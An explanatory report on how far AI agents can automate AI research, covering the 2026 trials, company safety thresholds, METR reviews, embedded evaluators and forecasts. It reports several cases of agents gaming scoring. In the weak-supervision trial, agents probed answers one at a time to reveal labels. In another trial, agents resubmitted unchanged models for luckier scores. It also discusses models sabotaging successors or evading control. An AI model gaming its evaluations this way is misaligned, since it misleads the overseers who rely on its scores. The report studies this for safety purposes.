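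Anthropic says that people's only meaningful role was setting the direction, but that role was substantial. Anthropic's staff chose a problem that was unusually easy to automate, designed the scoring, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without those starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under three times as much as the researchers, instead of four times. More detailed guidance made the results worse. A fixed workflow, for instance, kept agents from trying a small experiment before committing to a large one.

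People also had to catch cheating. The agents could submit answers as many times as they liked, so some changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see if it worked, so they didn't need the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and Anthropic disqualified the results.

The agents' best method also worked on new subjects, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Their second-best worked in mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the model's score rose by half a point, which could easily be noise. They suspect that their way of drawing out the larger model's preferences was too simple. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026)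 calls the method they tried the agents' most effective, but the technical report by Wen and colleagues identifies it as one that had recovered 78%. The failure may therefore not apply to the 97% method.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents a wider range of targets than the previous trial. It asked them to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitor checked the code for banned shortcuts, the agent would train the model for about half an hour on one chip and receive a score.

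Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed on each benchmark, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 43%, although the ordinary average is 63%.

The agents reduced all ten failures, closing between 26% of the gap for flattery and 96% for exploiting flawed measures of success. The gains carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large, which makes this better evidence of useful research than the April result. Chen and colleagues found that the improvement did not generalise when agents optimised for only one benchmark.

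For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours each and could not revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, since the agents could learn from many attempts and the people had only one.

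The agents' lead over humans also depends on whether one compares average or best results. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, compared with 20% for the average human proposal. But each run's result was the best of many attempts, and the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Picking the highest of about 150 scores also exaggerates how good the chosen method is. If repeated scores for one method typically vary by 3 points, the highest-scoring of 150 equally good methods will look about 8 points better than it really is.

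Chen and colleagues then tested whether agents needed to start from a researcher's idea. Thirty runs that began with a human idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. But the agents still depended on human research. On the flattery problem, 98% of their methods used one published technique, and removing the initial literature review cut the score from 29% to 21% in a single trial. On problems with good benchmarks and a large literature, agents may no longer need a person to suggest the method, but people still have to decide which problems are worth solving and build the benchmarks.

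The trial that came closest to autonomous self-replacement used a weaker Claude model to help train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 received an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%.

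Sonnet 5 improved the model's behaviour, but it had no part in the earlier training that made the model more capable, and it could not change the training method. The 65% may be too high, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same automated audit that produced the final score. The trial shows that a model can do one late step in building a more capable model, if people supply everything that comes before.

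### Two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could answer questions that came without a score, which neither Anthropic trial did. The researchers took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table differ from the data a model was trained on. The agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' authors reviewed the results.

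Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 to spend on AI and a separate allowance for chips. The researchers rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but neither paper made real progress on its question.

The engineering went well, and better than most of the collaborators had expected. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one software bug, and they also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the trial, nine of the eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

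The agents' judgment was much worse. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours, based on data too limited to justify doing so. It still had 110 hours before the original deadline, but instead of starting again, it wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not work. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

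More feedback might not have helped. Over fifteen rounds, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it caught many of the faults the authors later found. But it listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This fits Anthropic's finding that its models rarely improved on a researcher's good decision.

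Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software, in case their first setup had held the agents back. This agent found better data but made most of the same mistakes. It also spent its $3,000 in about two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the researchers who ran the trial disclose that they had publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had nothing worth publishing. These problems weaken the result, but they don't easily explain why agents stopped exploring with days left.

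In earlier trials, reviewers judged AI-written papers without knowing where the papers came from. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored high enough for acceptance at a conference workshop. Acceptance is weak evidence because reviewers often disagree, and a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each bad paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

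### A measurable target and an open question

Claude Opus 4.8 produced both the success on alignment failures and the rejected papers, so the difference in results can't be due to a better model. The table compares the three trials.

| | Weak supervision | Ten alignment failures | Unpublished papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' main model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| What people supplied | Problem, score and vague starting points | Failures, benchmarks and rules | Research question |
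| Feedback during the work | A number after every submission | A number after every method | Written AI reviews |
| Human comparison | Seven days of tuning known methods | Up to eight hours, with no revisions | Months of work on a full paper |
| Result | Agents far ahead | Agents ahead on all seven failures compared | Both papers rejected |

An agent can make progress with quite poor judgment if it gets a score after every attempt. If one change raises the score from 60% to 62% and another lowers it to 55%, the agent knows which to keep, even if it doesn't understand why. When it gets a review that lists twelve faults instead, it has to decide for itself which fault is fatal, whether it can be repaired, and when to abandon the idea.

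The trials also differ in their human comparisons. The Anthropic trials compared agents with people who had a few hours or days, while Kirgis and colleagues compared them with research that took months. A good researcher given six days might also have had a paper rejected. The rejections therefore show that agents could not produce research of that quality, but not how they compare with people under the same limits.

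A better experiment would give agents the same question in two forms. For the question about tables, researchers could build a hidden collection of altered tables and score every detector on it. One group of agents would see its score after each attempt, and another would get only the question. If the first group succeeded and the second failed, the missing skill would be deciding what to aim for. People would also do both versions, with the same time and budget.

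How much this skill matters depends on how much AI research has a measurable target. Anthropic thinks most progress comes from steady incremental work, while Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress depends on open questions. Anthropic also suggests that many cheap experiments could make up for a lack of research taste.

That strategy works only while experiments stay cheap. If one idea in fifty succeeds and each attempt costs $50, a success costs about $2,500, and an agent that chooses ideas poorly is still worth using. At $1 million an attempt, a success costs $50 million, and choosing the right idea becomes very valuable. Wen and colleagues kept each training run under two hours, which made trying many ideas practical, but a company deciding how to train its next large model has far fewer attempts.

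Wen and colleagues expect people to spend more of their time designing evaluations that agents can optimise without cheating. But designing evaluations is also research, and in METR's November test, staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful. Agents may therefore depend on people to design the evaluations that make their research succeed.

### AI that helps build AI

AI has already contributed to new versions of itself in small ways. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used Gemini models to propose changes to computer programs, tested each change automatically and built on the best ones. One of its results sped up a mathematical operation used in training Gemini, which slightly shortened the training. A 1% saving would take a day off a 100-day training run. But a one-off saving does not make the next saving easier to find, so it is not recursive self-improvement.

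More recently, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page safety report on the release doesn't mention this, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work the model did. The model it helped train was also smaller, so the case isn't evidence that AI can build a more capable successor.

*ZGCM-1*, by a Chinese research team (Jiyan He, Guang Liang and colleagues, 2026), gives a fuller account of how agents contributed to each step of building a language model. The model has about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Agents cleaned data, launched training jobs, diagnosed failures and tested the results. They also sped up training by finding ways to move data through the storage system faster.

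Nine of the model's main developers rated AI's autonomy on eleven tasks, and the team then agreed on a level for each. The team's L1 to L5 scale resembles Epoch AI's, but the levels aren't interchangeable.

| Level | What AI does | Tasks at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Helps with single steps | None |
| L2 | Follows procedures that people specify | Designing the model's architecture; designing learning algorithms |
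| L3 | Manages routine work, while people approve important decisions | The other seven |
| L4 | Plans and carries out work towards goals that people set | Running and monitoring experiments; deployment |
| L5 | Also chooses research goals and coordinates the stages | None |

Only one of the 99 individual ratings was L5. The ratings are the developers' opinions and cover only autonomy, but their pattern matches the trials. AI had the most freedom in work with a clear goal and the least in designing the model and how it learns.

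ZGCM-1 is also much smaller than leading models and probably less capable than the agents that helped build it, so it doesn't count as autonomous self-replacement.

### From a finished project to a successor

After its agents produce a good research result, a company still has much to do before it has a new model. The table rates how far published evidence shows AI doing each remaining step without people.

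| Step | Status | Best evidence so far | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the direction | Not shown | Agents chose methods after people had set the problem | Deciding what the next model needs and which research will get there |
| Preparing data | Partly shown | Sonnet 5 assembled alignment data for Opus 4.8; agents cleaned data for ZGCM-1 | Assembling all the data for a leading model |
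| Running a large training run | Partly shown | Agents launched and monitored jobs for ZGCM-1 | Managing a leading company's main run from start to finish |
| Recovering from faults | Partly shown | Agents fixed nearly every technical fault in the trial with unpublished papers | Doing so in a huge run, where a wrong repair could waste weeks |
| Judging whether the model is better and safe | Partly shown | Automated tests ranked methods for known failures | Finding failures that nobody has a test for |
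| Releasing the model | Partly shown | The ZGCM-1 team rated deployment L4 | Deciding whether and when to release |
| Getting computing power | Not shown | Agents used budgets that people gave them | Securing enough chips and power, and dividing them well |

AI may still be able to do a step marked "not shown". No company has published a trial in which agents could choose the goals for its next leading model or decide whether to release it. The evidence on choosing a research direction is more discouraging, because the agents given unpublished questions struggled even though people had chosen the questions for them.

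Judging the new model may be the hardest step to automate safely. An agent can test hundreds of methods against a benchmark that takes minutes, but some harmful behaviour may appear only after a model has worked for days. Chen and colleagues warn that AI's capabilities could therefore improve faster than its safety, where feedback takes longer. Some dangers may also be too new or rare to have a benchmark.

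The judge has to be more reliable in a self-improvement loop than in a single project. Suppose every new model has one serious flaw, and the automated judge catches it 90% of the time. Over five generations, the chance that at least one flaw gets through is 41%. The agents doing the research also have to be unable to influence the judge. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts to find a method. In most of these, agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that they reported, but they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

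Computing power is a separate obstacle, because even a good researcher can't train anything without chips. The agents in these trials could use chips only because people paid for them. Agents also had trouble managing their budgets. Some left most of the budget unused, and another ran out early. An AI that had to build its own chip factories and power plants would have to reach the later milestones that Cotra calls AI production.

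Anthropic could next extend the Sonnet 5 experiment by a generation. The newly trained Opus 4.8 would do the same job for a more capable model, without new human help, and Anthropic would compare the results. None of the trials described here has yet handed the research to the model it produced.

### Copying a model and replacing it

Autonomous self-replacement differs from self-replication, in which a model copies its own files to another computer and runs there. The UK AI Security Institute has found in controlled tests that AI models are getting better at many of the separate skills needed for self-replication. A model needs access to its files and somewhere to run to copy itself, but it doesn't need research ability, because the copy has the same abilities as the original.

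Self-replacement, by contrast, doesn't require a model to spread. A successor could run on the same company's chips after the company shuts the old model down. Copying could still speed up the research, since a thousand copies can test more ideas than one if they have enough chips.

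## Formal thresholds and outside review

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written AI research thresholds into their safety policies. A company that reaches one is supposed to strengthen its safeguards or make a fuller case that its models are safe, so someone at the company has to decide whether it has reached one. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had reached one of its thresholds, though it based this on what it expected of future models.

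### What the three policies require

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy repeatedly since 2023. Version 2.1, from March 2025, had one AI research threshold for the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research and another for the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The rate of effective scaling is roughly how fast effective compute grows. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In version 3.1, from April, Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities. The changes Anthropic lists for versions 3.2 and 3.3, the latter from May, do not affect this threshold.

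The clarified threshold is harder to reach. If researchers spend half of each research cycle waiting for experiments, doubling their productivity makes the cycle only 1.33 times as fast.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research, indicated either by a superhuman research-scientist agent or by a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and must already have them while developing a Critical one.

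OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, grouped AI research with a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. The 2025 version made self-replication a separate research category and dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the framework, after GPT-6 Astra came near the Critical level for cybersecurity, a separate category from AI research.

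The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two thresholds. AI meets the first if its use in AI development leaves progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and the second if it can fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI" at about the same total cost. The original May 2024 version gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of acceleration. The 2025 wording has no number, which leaves Google DeepMind more room to decide what counts as substantial acceleration.

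| Threshold | Condition | Tests ability or effect | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI can fully automate entry-level research | Ability | Human-speed equivalence, for junior work only |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | AI doubles the rate of progress in capabilities | Effect | Possibly before human-speed equivalence |
| OpenAI High | AI helps as much as a mid-career engineer for every researcher | Effect | Before human-speed equivalence |
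| OpenAI Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation in a fifth of the time | Either | Superhuman speed, though a fivefold effect could come earlier |
| Google DeepMind acceleration | Progress substantially faster than in the past | Effect | Possibly before human-speed equivalence |
| Google DeepMind automation | AI can do the work of any AI research team at similar cost | Ability | Human-speed equivalence |

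OpenAI describes Critical as fully automated AI research, which sounds like AI that autonomously builds its own replacement. However, OpenAI would accept a fivefold speedup in developing new models as evidence, and a company could achieve that while people still chose every project. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, also objects that OpenAI never explains how a superhuman research scientist would differ from today's AI, which is already superhuman at some narrow tasks.

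A company can test a model against an ability threshold before putting it to work, but it has to decide what counts as replacing a researcher. A threshold based on the AI's effect on research avoids that question and also covers AI that only helps researchers. However, the company can't measure that effect until it has let the AI affect its research.

### How to measure a doubling

Applying Anthropic's threshold requires measuring how fast its models are improving, comparing this with an earlier period, and working out how much of the difference is due to AI. The best published attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team worked at the company for eleven weeks, studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

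METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3.

METR is confident from the internal data that faster growth in computing power did not cause the faster progress after October 2025. Steady growth would not explain the change, because Anthropic was also adding computing power before then. If its supply for training tripled every year throughout, this would contribute equally to progress in both periods.

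METR also examined staffing records, since a company may speed up by hiring. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. This figure is a judgment, because there is no comparison with Anthropic working without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

On these central figures, AI alone has raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is not quite double. This is because total progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. For AI alone to double the rate at the same 80% share, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast, which is well within METR's range.

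The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's version 3.0 refers to progress from 2018 to 2024, while METR's comparison starts in March 2024. Suppose an index rose by 8 points a year in the older period, 12 in the newer one, and 20 now. Progress now would be 2.5 times as fast as in the older period and 1.7 times as fast as in the newer one. METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger.

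Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays two possible reasons for the lower figure. Earlier scores may have understated how good Anthropic's models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement.

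### Why the measurement comes late

A measure of this kind can confirm that progress has doubled in speed only after the faster pace has lasted for some time. Suppose an index normally rises by 12 points a year, and a model's score can be wrong by 3 points in either direction. If the pace doubles on 1 January, models will be only 3 points above the old trend by April, which could be measurement error. The change will be clear by the end of the year, when they are 12 points above it, but by then the company will have made two years' worth of progress in one.

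OpenAI's fivefold condition has the same problem, but with faster progress. If OpenAI waited four months to be sure that the speed-up would last, it would make as much progress in that time as in 20 months at the 2024 rate.

Public data add another delay, because companies use new models internally before they release them. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

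OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes shared thresholds that might avoid some of this delay. The thresholds would rely mainly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, alongside other tests. To pass the first threshold, a company would have to show that it could still monitor its models. Companies can measure perplexity as soon as a model has been trained, without waiting for a trend. But perplexity measures the model rather than its effect on research, so a company's agents could make research much faster without its models reaching a perplexity threshold. Comparing companies' models would also require a shared test text that none of the companies had trained on.

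### From "no" to "yes" in two months

Anthropic's public position changed quickly in the autumn of 2026:

| Date | Source | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic, on Claude Opus 4.6 | Cannot fully automate entry-level research, but this is becoming difficult to rule out |
| September | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | No sustained doubling of progress |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Progress about twice as fast, mostly because of AI |
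| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | The company has met the threshold |

In the system card that contained the September judgment, Anthropic also estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. A speed-up of 1.5 or 1.7 times is substantial but falls short of the threshold.

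Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the two seemingly contradictory November documents, published a day apart, can both be true because the system card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns the company's research as a whole. In an earlier version of the prospectus, Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the November amendment, it said that it had met it "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

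Anthropic relies partly on a forecast, so it doesn't have to wait another year for confirmation. But outsiders can't check a forecast about unreleased models, and a prospectus gives a company a legal reason to disclose risks early. The determination is therefore good evidence that Anthropic expects AI to double its progress, but weaker evidence that AI already has.

Others thought Anthropic had been slow to reach this conclusion. After reading her METR colleagues' assessment, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. METR also examined Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covered events up to 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If they had,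 the public learned of it about four months later.

The evidence on OpenAI is thinner. OpenAI claims to have built a research intern, but this doesn't settle whether it has reached the High threshold. An intern is junior to the mid-career engineer in that threshold, and this one may save some researchers far more time than others. In June, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, although cheating had prevented it from reliably measuring the model's time horizon. METR's judgment is evidence against autonomous self-replacement, but it doesn't rule out a large speed-up with people in charge.

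### How AI can lead a quarter of the work without doubling progress

Anthropic's finding that AI led 26% of its AI research in August is compatible with September's "no sustained doubling", because the 26% concerns who does the work, while the threshold concerns how fast models improve. Even if the AI-led work took no time, the other 74% would have to go about 1.5 times as fast for research as a whole to take half as long.

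A rise in the share of research led by AI should also take time to affect capabilities, because the resulting ideas must first go into a trained model. The models that Anthropic released in September came from research over the preceding months, and AI had led less than 1% of that work in February.

Staff estimates of their own productivity differ even more from company-wide progress. In informal Slack polls in October, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little thought.

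Anthropic's researchers also told METR that AI mostly assisted them and seldom made important contributions on its own. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, while Anthropic rated none of its research as running without people. METR had warned in the spring that this could happen.

### Sixteen employees and a 50% box

That warning came in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the company's February 2026 report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk because it could not fully automate research. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

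METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research and that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but did not think Anthropic's evidence established this. The most important question in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%.

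The way Anthropic ran the survey could also have made the model look weaker. Anthropic told employees in the introduction that their answers would help rule the threshold in or out, and it put the question under a heading that referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". It asked the five people whose first answers implied a higher risk to clarify, but did not follow up with those who gave reassuring answers. One of the five never directly answered the question, although Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but it had only summaries of them.

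METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%. It also suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and research spending, which might give earlier warning than staff opinion.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of its own tests and because people had used Claude Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Neither organization has a record of public use for models used only inside Anthropic, and those models are the first to speed up the company's research.

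METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had treated full automation as the point where danger begins. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people chose only the overall direction, research would not count as fully automated under Anthropic's test. But METR thought progress could still become massively faster, leaving less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour in each new model. Anthropic's doubling threshold addresses this objection because it doesn't depend on whether people remain involved.

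### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model may already have done harm inside the company by then, for example by sabotaging its successor.

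For the AI research thresholds, access to a company's internal records would make several claims easier to check:

| Question | What a company can publish | What an embedded evaluator could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Has progress doubled? | Scores for released models | Scores for unreleased models, with dates |
| Is AI the cause? | An overall estimate | Computing and staffing records, and interviews |
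| Do employees believe AI could replace a researcher? | A summary of a survey | The wording, the original answers and any follow-up |
| Do people still make the decisions? | The share of work AI leads | How often supervisors change or reject AI's plans |

Anthropic said on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. METR's study of acceleration was a separate project that began before the September pledge, according to ETV Bharat, but it gives an idea of what such access can reveal.

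The public may see little of the evidence behind an outside review. Anthropic left METR free to state its main conclusions, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued, reasonably, that publishing how AI sped up research would help others go faster. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without publishing the redacted evidence.

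OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and its monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

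None of these assignments includes checking whether OpenAI has reached its self-improvement thresholds. The GreaterWrong post had objected that self-improvement was the only risk category without an outside evaluator in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. The November programme helps outsiders judge whether OpenAI can control its agents, but not how much those agents speed up its research.

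The assessors' access is also narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Slack access would be especially useful for measuring automation. Anthropic drew on its own Slack messages to build its automation index, and an assessor could not repeat that exercise at OpenAI without access to OpenAI's messages.

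Assessors also face limits on what they can publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Apollo Research cannot use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the assessors establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may disclose that. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that in early October OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information.

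The independence of outside reviewers is also a concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation and that the two companies already run a joint business group. METR took no payment for its acceleration study, according to Bot Mutiny, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

Embedded evaluators could also check whether companies keep their promises to slow down. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research would be exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot see whether Anthropic follows the rule, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

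The rule would slow a self-improvement loop only slightly, even if Anthropic follows it exactly. In the earlier example from Burtsev's model, with an *R* of 1.5 and six months between generations, adding 14 days to each generation lowers the limit on growth from 2.25-fold a year to about 2.1-fold. The pause gives Anthropic two weeks to test a model before it starts helping to build its successor, and an evaluator with access to the logs could check whether the model was idle during that time.

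## Forecasts of when each milestone arrives

Anthropic based its announcement that it had reached its research threshold partly on what it expected of future models. Dates for the later milestones depend entirely on such expectations, and published dates range from 2027 to after 2050. Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different events, and partly because their dates depend heavily on a few assumptions that nobody can yet test.

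### From a trend to a date

The most detailed published method is the AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model. It starts from METR's time horizons but relates them to effective compute rather than calendar dates, because the trend over time could slow if companies add chips and staff more slowly. A forecaster chooses how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the fitted curve gives the effective compute required. The model then estimates when a leading company will have that much.

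Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and time horizons double every four months. Each doubling then requires about 2.2 times as much effective compute, so nine doublings require 1,000 times as much. A company would complete those nine doublings in three years, or in 4.3 years if compute growth slowed to fivefold a year.

The model also accounts for AI helping with research, which speeds up the growth of effective compute. It allows for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon needs less effective compute than the last. It produces a range of dates by running many simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. How soon the superhuman AI researcher follows the Automated Coder depends mainly on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves.

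The forecasters then adjust the model's results using their own judgment. In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a second way to date the Automated Coder, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. A speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters extrapolate the speed-up minus 1. If *u* is today's speed-up, *U* is the speed-up at the milestone and *d* is the doubling time, the wait is

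*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)].

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are a twofold speed-up today, a twentyfold speed-up at the milestone and a doubling time of five months. On these estimates, reaching the milestone takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

| Estimate changed | Wait from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
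| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, based on Anthropic's staff surveys | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 32-fold speed-up at the milestone, the full model's median | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 1.2-fold speed-up today, the higher figure from METR's second trial | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04-fold speed-up today, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 44 months | April 2030 |

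The evidence for the doubling time is weak. Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of 1.25 with one model and 4 with another about seven months later, which implies a doubling time of two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second model was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for colleagues who think growth is slower. The first survey covered only heavy users of Claude Code, and the second figure is a different kind of average. The calculation is also very sensitive to the smaller figure. If the first speed-up had been 1.5, the unadjusted doubling time would be 2.7 months.

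The third method uses revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points that AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess what a leading company's revenue would be when it first had an Automated Coder, then extend the trend to that amount.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and already had dates in mind. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their views. Lifland also saw the simple model's results before choosing his inputs for the speed-up method.

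### The assumptions that move the date most

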